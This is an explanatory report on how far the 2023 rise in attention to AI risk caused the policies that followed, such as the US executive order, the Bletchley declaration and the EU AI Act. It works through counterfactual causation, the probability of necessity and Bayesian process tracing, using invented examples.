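# What the 2023 surge of attention to AI risk caused in AI policy, and what would have come anyway

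## The 2023 surge and the policies that followed it

In 2023, governments and companies acted on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) on a larger scale than ever before. President Joe Biden signed a long executive order on AI, twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the dangers of the most advanced systems, EU negotiators settled the terms of a comprehensive AI law, and fifteen companies made public promises about safety. These steps came within about a year of the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, and within nine months of the first of two public warnings, signed by well-known scientists, that people might lose control of AI or die out because of it. Observers still disagree about what caused these steps.

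"The surge" means the rise in public, media and official attention to AI risk between the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the end of 2023. It had two strands. The first, which this report calls capability shock, was people's amazement at what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do and the conclusions they drew for themselves. The second was catastrophic-risk advocacy, the organised effort to persuade the public or officials that AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or extinction.

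### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT with little fanfare as a free research preview. The launch post listed the chatbot's faults, including a tendency to write plausible nonsense, and asked users for feedback (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI had built ChatGPT on a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training in early 2022, so the core technology was most of a year old when it amazed the public. Part of the amazement must have come from anyone now being able to talk to it for free.

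How many people did so is uncertain. Bove (2023), in *The A.I. revolution is here*, reported an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS of more than 100 million monthly users in little more than two months. TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram about two and a half years. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) put more trust in a press figure of over 30 million users after two months, which came from two people who knew the company's numbers. Even the lower figure is very large for a product that age. Traders' expectations also changed. In a JPMorgan Chase survey that Bove cites, more than half of them named AI and machine learning as the force most likely to disrupt markets over the next three years, up from a quarter the year before.

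OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported that the model still had some of the old limitations but, by OpenAI's own account, achieved top-level scores on standardised tests including the bar exam.

The first mass warning, dated eight days later, was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. During it, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research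 could continue.

Their reasons were a mixture. They asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, whether people should automate away all the jobs, and whether anyone should risk "loss of control of our civilization". They also gave governments a shopping list:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks to tell synthetic content from real
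- audits and certification
- liability for harm
- public money for safety research

Some of these ideas reappear in the policies of the following autumn. That is a reason to look for a link, though several of the ideas had been circulating for years.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed the letter with hundreds of others on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. The letter's printed date of 22 March is not reliable enough for comparing events before and after it in days. The institute's count of signatures eventually reached 31,810.

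### May 2023

On Monday 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, announced that he had left Google. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly. He had once believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he changed his mind because models such as GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a human brain, yet knew vastly more than any one person and were starting to reason with common sense. Two days after his interview with *The New York Times*, he spoke of an "existential threat" at a technology conference. Hinton said that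 stopping might be rational, but he did not endorse a halt, since he thought it naive to expect one when companies and countries compete.

That same week, on 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Microsoft (Satya Nadella) and Google (Sundar Pichai) at the White House. Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger" (Associated Press, *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks*). In its readout of the meeting, the White House (2023) listed officials' concerns about risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but did not list extinction among them.

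The second mass warning, on 30 May, was entirely about extinction risk. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center said in a preamble that it kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement would let experts and public figures see how many others shared that concern. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Altman and Amodei, who had visited the White House less than four weeks earlier. No leader from Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

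Signing the pause letter meant endorsing a specific halt and a programme of regulation. The extinction statement contains no policy, which probably helps explain why the heads of three leading labs could sign it.

### July to December 2023

The first official product of the year was a set of voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which Biden announced on 21 July. According to the White House fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies would test systems before release, partly through independent experts, and the tests would cover biological and cyber risks. They would also protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their systems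 could and could not do. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records. Both times, officials described the commitments as a step toward an executive order they were already drafting.

Biden signed that order on 30 October. Published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it covers subjects ranging from fraud, discrimination and workers' rights to biological weapons. Its best-known provision was a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Developers had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). According to *Frontier AI Regulation*, by the AI policy researchers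 Anderljung and Korinek (2024), no model then in existence had been trained with that much computation.

Two days later the British government opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, which the United States and China both attended. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants accepted that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or by accident. They also mentioned bias, privacy and fairness, so the declaration covered most of that year's concerns about AI. Ministers told the UK Parliament afterwards that Britain had launched an AI Safety Institute to test models, and that Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the science.

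In the year's last large event, on 8 December, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, reached political agreement on the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 (ERA Portal Austria, *Council and EP reach agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). They agreed to ban some uses of AI, such as social scoring. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, also lists safeguards for general-purpose AI, the EU's term for models that can do many different tasks, and fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

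### How the two strands overlapped

For sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's release, public attention went mostly to the product itself. From late March 2023 onwards, amazement at AI and organised warnings about it reinforced each other. The pause letter used GPT-4 as the benchmark for what labs should stop building, and Hinton cited the same model when he explained his change of mind. The executives who sold these products also signed the statement about extinction. Reporters made little effort to separate the amazement from the warnings. The Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) described sounding alarms about AI as a popular pastime "in the ChatGPT era".

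The commitments, the executive order, the summit and the EU deal all came after both strands had begun, so their timing cannot show which strand influenced them, or whether either did.

### Six groups of outcomes

Much of what people credit to the surge, or blame on it, falls into six groups. Two began before ChatGPT existed, and one took place mostly in 2024.

- US export controls on AI chips restrict what American firms may sell to China. The Commerce Department introduced them in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, and in late 2026 they remain in force, with exceptions that the Trump administration began to grant in 2025.
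- The EU AI Act sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. It has been law since 1 August 2024, and an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 where the system is part of another product, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains.
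- The US executive order of October 2023 no longer exists. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as the notes to the US Code on CounselStack show, and in a later order in the Federal Register (2025) he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under it.
- State AI bills reached their peak of attention in 2024 with California's SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed a narrower transparency law, SB 53, a year later.
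- The international initiatives include the Bletchley summit, a set of principles from the G7 countries, and the government institutes that test models. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the British institute still operates, since 2025 under the name AI Security Institute.
- Safety teams at the frontier AI companies, together with the written policies that tie a model's release to the results of safety tests, multiplied in 2023. OpenAI dissolved the most prominent new team in 2024, while the leading companies still publish policies of this kind.

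### Three accounts of the cause

Each of these outcomes has three competing explanations. Different explanations can be true of different policies, or of different clauses in the same policy.

On the first account, the surge produced the policies, and the warnings gave it much of its force. Without the alarm of 2023, the laws and summits would not have come. Michael Frank took a position close to this in *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He wrote that the extinction statement and the standing of its signatories had "demanded the attention of leaders around the world" for regulating AI. Frank's claim is about attention, which can fade before anybody passes a law. He added that supporters of the EU AI Act considered discrimination a greater threat than extinction.

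The second account is that the technology itself prompted the policies. Once hundreds of millions of people and their representatives had seen what the new models could do, governments would have acted even if nobody had organised a letter. Anderljung and Korinek write that the launch of ChatGPT caught the world off guard and "opened policymakers’ eyes" to harms ranging from disinformation to biological weapons, and that concern about those dangers led to a flurry of proposals. They do not mention the pause letter or the extinction statement as causes, but they also do not claim that the warnings made no difference, as the strong form of this account does.

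According to the third, the policies descend from work that officials had begun before 2023, and the surge gets credit for them because of its timing. The Biden White House described its own conduct this way. In its readout of the May meeting, it presented its engagement with the companies as building on two earlier documents: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which it had issued in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, and the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, began work on in 2021 and published in January 2023. An administration has its own reasons to present new measures as the continuation of old ones, but Biden also named both documents in the civil rights passage of his October 2023 executive order.

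## Stating the question: which cause, which outcome, compared with what

Whether the surge caused the AI Act depends on which outcome is meant. The European Commission proposed the Act nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, and negotiators settled its terms a year after the release. Two people who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether the surge caused the Act. The one who says no is probably thinking of the law's existence, and the one who says yes may be thinking of its date or its safeguards for general-purpose AI.

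Answering the question requires specifying which cause to remove, which feature of the outcome to explain, and which alternative history to compare with the real one. The reason, as Fearon (1991) explains in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, is that explaining why an event happened means explaining why it happened rather than something else, and historians often leave that alternative unstated.

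### The cause to take away

We could compare the real 2023 with one that had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public's amazement at them but no organised warnings, one that had the warnings but no chatbots, or one that had neither. The second is hard to imagine because the warnings that spring were partly about GPT-4. But ranking the two causes requires at least the first two comparisons, as Fearon points out.

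The answer also depends on how we imagine the cause being removed. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, Virmajoki (2020) asks what he would have eaten one morning if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. He would have had bread if his children had finished the oatmeal, but if he had skipped the shopping, there would have been no bread either. He advises removing the cause in a way that doesn't itself affect the outcome. For ChatGPT, we could imagine that OpenAI had the same model but delayed the launch by six months. If we instead imagined that language models had never worked, so much else would be different that we could learn little about the launch.

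### The feature to explain

A policy has at least five features that a cause might affect. For the AI Act they give these questions:

- **Existence:** would the EU have adopted a binding general law on AI at all?
- **Date:** would negotiators have reached a deal by December 2023?
- **Content:** would the law have covered general-purpose AI?
- **Strictness:** would fines have gone as high as 7% of worldwide turnover?
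- **Survival:** would the same duties have come through the amendments of 2026?

The 2021 proposal is good evidence that some law was coming, but weaker evidence of when, because proposals can stall for years.

People most often confuse what caused a policy to exist with what determined its date. In an example from Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2008), heavy rain falls in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and the forest burns in June. Without the rain, it would have burned in May. They conclude that the rain caused the fire to happen in June rather than May, but did not cause the fire. The surge may have brought policy forward, where the rain delayed the fire. If the EU would otherwise have agreed on its law in 2025, the surge accelerated the deal to 2023 but did not cause the law to exist.

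Strictness comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no question fits it badly. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) covers outcomes with ordered levels, and gives the probability that an outcome now at one level would have been at another without the cause. One of its methods for calculating an exact probability assumes that the cause can raise the outcome by at most one level. That assumption is doubtful for legislation, because an alarmed parliament can go straight from voluntary guidance to heavy fines.

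### The alternative history

Without experiments, Fearon argues, the only two ways to test a causal claim are to compare real cases that differ in the cause or to imagine the same case without it. There is no second EU that missed the 2023 surge, so some imagining is unavoidable. Some historians object to this, and A. J. P. Taylor held that a historian should never speculate about what did not happen. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) argues that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, since both depend on their assumptions, their logic and their fit with the evidence.

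Fearon sets two conditions for an imagined case. The conclusion must follow from credible general principles and known facts, and the absence of the cause must be "cotenable" with those facts, meaning they could still have held without it. His example is the theory that European leaders' faith in striking first was a major cause of the First World War. A critic replied that countries with purely defensive armies could not have protected their allies, which might have led to other wars. So one cannot remove the leaders' faith in striking first and assume that everything else in 1914 would have stayed the same.

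The same objection applies to 2023. Without the extinction warnings, reporters and legislators might have given more time to discrimination or disinformation, which might have led to a different law rather than no law. A critic has to show that the absence of the warnings would have changed something else that mattered to the policy. Arguing that the warnings were bound to come once GPT-4 existed does not show this.

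Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria for a sound counterfactual:

1. **Clarity:** specify the cause and the outcome.
2. **Logical consistency:** the principles that connect them must fit with each other and with the imagined change.
3. **Historical consistency**, or the minimal-rewrite rule: alter as few well-established facts as possible.
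4. **Theoretical consistency:** rely on well-established theory.
5. **Statistical consistency:** rely on well-established statistical patterns.
6. **Projectability:** the connecting principles must have implications that one can test on other real cases.

The fourth and fifth tests are hard to meet in politics because it has few established laws. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, relaxes the statistical test to require only consistency with empirical evidence of any kind, including records of what leaders intended to do.

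The minimal-rewrite rule is the most useful in practice. Levy's good examples are an assassin missing and a few ballots changing the result of an election, because each changes one thing and leaves institutions and public attitudes as they were. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a bad example, since whatever produced it would have changed much else. By this standard, a 2023 in which the Center for AI Safety never published its one-sentence statement in May is a better counterfactual than one in which no scientist worried about AI, because it would require changing far less.

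Levy reports the historian Paul Schroeder's complaint that minor counterfactuals change too little to explain what really happened, and major ones change too much. For example, if we remove only the extinction statement and keep the pause letter and Hinton's interviews, policy may hardly change, but that would not show that the warnings as a whole were unimportant. Virmajoki objects that even a far-fetched change can reveal a real cause. Both have a point, so it is probably best to try a small removal and a large one, and to trust the result of the large one less.

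Levy adds a check for later events that would have put history back on its old course. People often attribute American escalation in Vietnam to a 1965 Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another soon comes along. Similarly, if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, another company's chatbot might have caused the same alarm a few months later. In that case, the launch mattered a great deal for the spring of 2023 but much less for 2025.

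The most serious objection is that nobody can trace distant consequences. In a later essay that Levy summarises, Fearon used simple computer-generated patterns that are predictable over a few steps but irregular over many. He concluded that counterfactuals deserve trust only over short ranges, where the mechanisms are well understood and do not yet interact chaotically. Longer arguments are also less likely to hold as a whole. If each of five steps had, for illustration, an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance. A claim about which clauses the surge put into the deal of December 2023 is therefore much easier to defend than a claim about how Europe would regulate AI in 2026 if the surge had not happened.

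People also choose the alternative histories that suit them. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) found that professional observers of world politics rejected near-miss scenarios that undermined their preferred account of the past. Campaigners who want credit for a law, and opponents who want to blame them for it, are tempted to do the same. Writing down the cause, feature and comparison before looking at the evidence helps prevent this.

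### When two causes are each enough

The simplest test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. David Lewis gave this idea its modern philosophical form in 1973. As Halpern and Pearl summarise his account, one event causes another if a chain of events links them and each event in the chain would not have happened without the one before.

The test fails when another cause would have produced the same outcome. Halpern and Pearl describe two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. Either match alone would have burned down the whole forest, so by the simple test neither arsonist caused the fire. This is called overdetermination, which means that two or more causes operated and each was enough on its own.

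In pre-emption, one cause produces the outcome first and prevents the other from doing so. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Her throw shatters the bottle, even though Billy's would have shattered it a moment later.

In Halpern and Pearl's solution, an event is roughly a cause if the outcome depends on it in some altered situation, provided the alteration does not interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome. If the second arsonist had stayed at home, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first is a cause, and the second is a cause for the same reason. The condition about not interfering rules out Billy, because his rock never touched the intact bottle. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) recounts how researchers have since refined the definition considerably.

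In an invented example, a minister will set up an institute to test AI models if either her officials or the newspapers press for one. In June both do, and she acts on both requests. This is overdetermination, because the institute would have come in June even if only one of them had pressed for it. Now suppose instead that the officials plan to ask in September, but the newspapers campaign in June, so the minister acts and the officials drop their plan. The newspapers pre-empted the officials and caused the institute, even though the country would have had one by the end of the year anyway.

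Telling these cases apart takes evidence of how the cause led to the outcome. Halpern and Pearl compare it to a trial over which of two gunmen killed a man, where it matters which side the bullet entered from. For a policy, the equivalent might be a dated drafting instruction, or a clause that officials copied from an earlier paper. The strength of such evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the document is under one explanation than under its rival.

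*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) argues that we should treat a possible cause as pre-empted only if independent evidence supports that. The surge drew much more attention than the official work that began before it, but that is not evidence that the official work had stopped mattering.

### The probability of necessity

Usually nobody knows for certain whether a policy would have come without the surge, so the answer has to be a probability. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. In its simple form it is

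(P(outcome with cause) − P(outcome without cause)) / P(outcome with cause).

For example, suppose that out of 100 similar countries, 60 would pass an AI law within a year of a surge, and 15 would pass one without a surge. If a surge never stops a country from passing a law, those 15 are among the 60, and the other 45 would pass one only because of the surge. The chance that a country picked at random from the 60 needed the surge is therefore 45 out of 60, or 75%.

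This reasoning assumes that the cause never prevents the outcome, which statisticians call monotonicity. *A nonparametric projection-based estimator for the probability of causation* (2018) gives an example where this assumption is safe, since a high dose of radioactivity does not cure anybody's radiation sickness. The assumption is less safe in politics, where loud warnings can provoke a backlash that kills a bill, and a hurried weak measure can replace a stronger one. If a surge would have blocked the law in some of the 15 countries, then more than 45 of the 60 needed the surge, so without monotonicity the formula gives only a minimum.

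The formula also assumes no confounding: no third factor makes both the cause and the outcome more likely. AI progress is an obvious candidate for such a factor, since better models made public alarm more likely and would have given legislators reasons to act even without it. Anyone who uses the quiet years before 2023 to estimate the chance of a law without the surge will set it too low, because models were weaker then, and will therefore overstate the surge's effect. *Causes of Effects via a Bayesian Model Selection Procedure* (2018) notes that the assumption is reasonable for randomised studies but weakly justified for observational data, which is the only kind available for the surge.

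The error can also go the other way and be very large. Tian and Pearl describe a hypothetical lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients who took the drug died, against 14 in 1,000 who did not, so the simple formula gives a probability of necessity of 12.5%. Among patients who chose for themselves, only 2 in 1,000 who took it died, against 28 in 1,000 who did not. Together, the two datasets imply that every patient who chose the drug and died would have lived without it. Terminally ill patients had avoided the drug, so nobody who chose to take it was already dying.

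A single law doesn't provide thousands of cases to count, as a medical study can, so the probabilities are judgements. The formula only makes people state them and keeps them consistent. Tian and Pearl warn that their methods suit economic systems less well than medicine, because outside shocks keep changing the conditions.

### Why the answer depends on a date

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law has a 15% chance of passing in each year without a surge and a 60% chance in each year with one. Without a surge, the chance that it still has not passed after three years is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%, so the chance that it has passed is about 39%. With a surge the chance is about 94%. The probability of necessity for passage within three years is therefore (94 − 39) / 94, or about 59%. Other horizons give very different results:

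| Horizon | Passed without a surge | Passed with a surge | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 60% | 75% |
| 3 years | 39% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 years | 56% | 99% | 44% |
| 10 years | 80% | almost 100% | 20% |
| 20 years | 96% | almost 100% | 4% |

The surge is the same in every row. One person can say it was probably necessary for the law and another that the law would probably have come anyway, and both can be right if the first means within three years and the second within ten. The probability that the surge was necessary is above 50% only when the surge more than doubles the chance of passage. In this example, the chance without a surge passes 50% in the fifth year, so after that no cause could double it.

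The surge can be important even if the figure at ten years is low. *Double Variable Importance Matching to Estimate Distinct Causal Effects on Event Probability* (2026) fixes a cut-off date in advance and measures two effects separately: whether the event happens before the cut-off and, if it does, how soon. With a cut-off of ten years, the invented surge raises the chance of a law from 80% to almost 100%. Among laws that pass before the cut-off, it cuts the average wait from 4.2 years to 1.7. The extra years under a law may matter a lot if AI is changing quickly.

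Attribution to the surge shrinks over longer horizons only if the law could still pass later without a surge. Suppose a change of government makes the law impossible to pass after the third year, with or without a surge. Then the probability of necessity is 59% at three years and still 59% at twenty, because no country that failed to pass the law by year three can pass it later. So anyone who claims that a policy "would have come anyway" has to say by when, and why it could still have passed that late.

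## Reading documents and testimony for evidence of cause

The surge happened only once, so an estimate of whether it was necessary for a particular policy has to rest on what officials wrote at the time, whom they met and what they said afterwards. Political scientists call this process tracing. They test causal explanations of a single case against evidence about the steps that led to the outcome. Researchers list the rival explanations, work out what evidence should be in the record if each were true, search for it, and weigh what they find.

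### Rival explanations and their predictions

The rival explanations need to be specific. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, warn against comparing an explanation with its bare negation. Suppose police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger to A, but weak evidence if the only other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. So nobody can say how strongly the glove counts against "A did not do it" without asking who else might have. "The surge did not cause the law" is too broad in the same way, because it covers officials who were already at work, a foreign law that forced them to act, and a scandal at home, each of which would leave different evidence.

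Suppose the government of an invented country announces in November 2023 that developers of the largest AI models must report their safety tests. Would this requirement have come by the end of 2024 without the surge? The surge explanation is that the ministry had no serious plan for a reporting requirement before 2023's surge and would not have introduced one in time without it. The ministry explanation is that officials were already working towards the requirement and would have finished by the end of 2024 anyway.

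If the surge explanation is right, the ministry's files from 2022 should contain little on the subject, and the first order to start drafting should date from 2023. If the ministry explanation is right, the files should contain earlier drafts, records of staff assigned to the work and perhaps a timetable. Ministers would have talked about AI a great deal in 2023 under either explanation, so collecting their speeches would do little to show which is right. These predictions, like the question, are best written down before the search.

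Fairfield and Charman also want the explanations to exclude one another, which is difficult when causes combine. Where two motives may both have mattered, they suggest five explanations, ranging from mainly one motive, through an equal mixture, to mainly the other. The same scale would suit the mixture of amazement and organised warnings in 2023, although each extra step makes it harder to say what the record should contain if a given explanation is true.

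### The four classic tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests that evidence can provide. They differ in how much it matters whether an explanation passes or fails. For the surge explanation in the invented country, they might look like this:

| Test | What the researcher looks for | If it is there | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A speech in which the minister quotes the extinction statement | Slight support | Slight doubt |
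| Hoop | A final decision on the duty that dates from after ChatGPT's release | The explanation survives, but gains little | The explanation is out |
| Smoking gun | An order to start drafting the duty because of the extinction statement | Strong support | Little lost |
| Doubly decisive | Complete files in which all work on the duty begins with such an order | The explanation wins and its rival is out | The explanation is out |

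Every policy of late 2023 came after ChatGPT and the warnings, including those that officials had planned for years, so timing alone can't show that the surge caused a policy. People who credit the surge often treat this timing as a smoking gun when it is only a hoop test. Even the smoking gun in the table is not proof, because an official who had wanted the duty all along might cite the extinction statement as the argument most likely to persuade the minister at the time.

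Doubly decisive evidence is rare in politics because it requires nearly complete records. Researchers more often approximate it by using hoop tests to eliminate some explanations and weaker evidence to support one that remains.

Fairfield and Charman would drop the four categories because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. They cite a published example of a smoking gun in which the evidence had a probability of 0.2 under one explanation and 0.05 under its rival. The evidence was therefore only four times as probable under the favoured explanation, which gives that explanation some support but is too weak to count as a smoking gun.

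### Weighing evidence by degree

Their alternative is to use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Put in terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

To estimate the likelihood ratio, the researcher imagines that each explanation in turn is true and asks how surprising the evidence would then be.

Suppose that a researcher in the invented country starts at even odds, and then finds a draft of the reporting duty from spring 2022, before ChatGPT. Ministries write many papers that go nowhere, so a draft could turn up even if the surge was necessary. Give that a probability of 0.1. If the ministry was going to adopt the duty anyway, a draft is much more likely, with a probability of, say, 0.6. The chance that the surge was necessary is now

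(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.05 / 0.35,

or about 14%. Someone who had begun at 80% would now be at 40%, and someone who had begun at 20% would be at 4%. They still disagree, but all of them should have moved the same way. When people cannot agree on where to start, Fairfield and Charman suggest trying several starting points, or reporting only the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own.

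If the researcher searches and finds no draft, the chance that the surge was necessary rises from 50% to 69%, because the probability of finding none is 0.9 if the surge was necessary and 0.4 if it was not. This assumes that the researcher could see all the files. If the ministry releases only a random half of its drafts, finding none raises the chance only to 58%. Finding one is still as strong evidence as before, because the probabilities of finding one fall to 0.05 and 0.3, and their ratio is still one to six.

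Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, where each 10 decibels multiplies the likelihood ratio by ten. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, or a thousand to one, as decisive. The 2022 draft provides about 8 decibels, or roughly six to one.

Further evidence multiplies the odds again, but the researcher has to judge how probable each new item is given the evidence already found. Suppose an official says the ministry had planned the duty for years, a statement twice as probable under the ministry explanation. Together with the draft, her statement lowers the chance that the surge was necessary to about 8%. But if she had refreshed her memory by reading the draft, she would probably have said the same thing under either explanation, and the chance should stay near 14%.

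Fairfield and Charman apply the method to the 2005 repeal of a Chilean tax subsidy for the rich. The right-wing opposition had always resisted repeal. Fairfield's explanation is that the opposition's candidate had complained about inequality during the presidential campaign, and the president publicly challenged the opposition to act on it. One rival explanation is that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus. Another is that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose by then, because fewer of their assets qualified for the subsidy.

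Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that the coalition had considered repeal in several earlier reforms and had given up each time. She and Charman count this as 30 decibels, or a thousand to one, against the consensus explanation, since the institutions had been the same then. They count it as only 3 decibels, or two to one, against the explanation about assets, because the assets had been shrinking all along and might have reached a tipping point in 2005. Likewise, showing that a ministry had failed for years to pass an AI law would be good evidence that something changed in 2023, but it wouldn't help much in deciding whether ChatGPT or the warnings caused the change.

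Nobody measured any of these numbers, and Fairfield and Charman admit that using numbers can give vague judgements a false precision. They think the method is most useful when scholars disagree, because it shows whether they differ over the starting odds, the honesty of a witness or the weight of a particular document. Their full analysis of the Chilean case is longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases, and other scholars have questioned whether the benefits are worth the effort. Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021) defend the method against those doubts in *Understanding Bayesianism*.

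### How each kind of evidence misleads

A dated draft is usually the best evidence of where a policy came from, but it proves only that somebody had the idea by then. Governments often abandon drafts, and the surge may have revived one that had stalled. It helps to check whether the draft was already making progress, for instance whether it had a budget or the agreement of other ministries. A draft may also contain only part of the final policy. If a 2022 draft includes a reporting duty but no penalties, it is evidence that the duty didn't need the surge, but not evidence about the penalties.

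Two people seldom write the same unusual sentence by chance, so copied text is good evidence that one document reached the author of another, though both may have copied a third. It doesn't show that the document changed a policy. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement in September 2023, praised the American companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and within months pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. If he is right, she repeated the warning, but it did not make her want a stricter law.

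Lobbying records are a poor guide to influence because they measure activity. Dür (2008) explains in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that some groups lobby mainly to attract or keep members. Powerful groups may hardly need to lobby because officials anticipate their reaction, as the European Commission probably does with farmers whenever it considers reforming agricultural policy. Other groups lobby in private, or before a proposal is public.

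Even a well-documented meeting can fit several explanations. According to the New Statesman (2026), Demis Hassabis briefed Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, in 2023 about whether AI posed an existential threat. Hassabis signed the extinction statement that year, but he also ran Google DeepMind and knew better than almost anyone what the new models could do. The briefing could have been advocacy, corporate lobbying, expert advice or, quite possibly, all three.

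Personnel moves are weak evidence of cause, mainly because governments tend to hire people who already agree with them. An adviser from a think tank focused on catastrophic risk may have changed the minister's mind, or may have got the job because the minister was already worried. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* criticizes such ties, but concedes that two officials' links to a think tank do not mean that the think tank or its donors were "dictating their opinions".

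Outside money for AI policy staff was not new in 2023. In April 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, Winters (2022) discussed reports in *Playing Both Sides* that the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. The presence of such staff in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that the surge put them there.

Officials' memories are often the only evidence about a private decision. Dür warns that people forget, read later knowledge back into earlier events, and turn unconnected events into a story. They also have reasons to mislead, since lobbyists like to claim an impact and decision-makers like to say that nobody influenced them.

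Fairfield and Charman advise treating the evidence as "this official said X", rather than as X, and asking how likely the official would be to say it under each explanation. In the Chilean case, a finance ministry official and the former president both credited the president's challenge to the opposition. The story made their own side look good, so they might have told it even if it was false. Fairfield and Charman judged the two men sincere and well informed, and gave their statements a weight of 10 decibels, or ten to one. They counted the statements as a single piece of evidence because the president and the ministry had presumably discussed the matter. Someone who trusted the witnesses less would choose a lower figure, and it is hard to say who would be right.

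### Comparing what groups asked for with what they got

Because records of lobbying are very incomplete, some researchers compare each group's demands with the outcome instead of tracing the process in between. Dür calls this measuring preference attainment. It can pick up influence through any channel, including secret ones, and is easier to repeat across many laws than process tracing.

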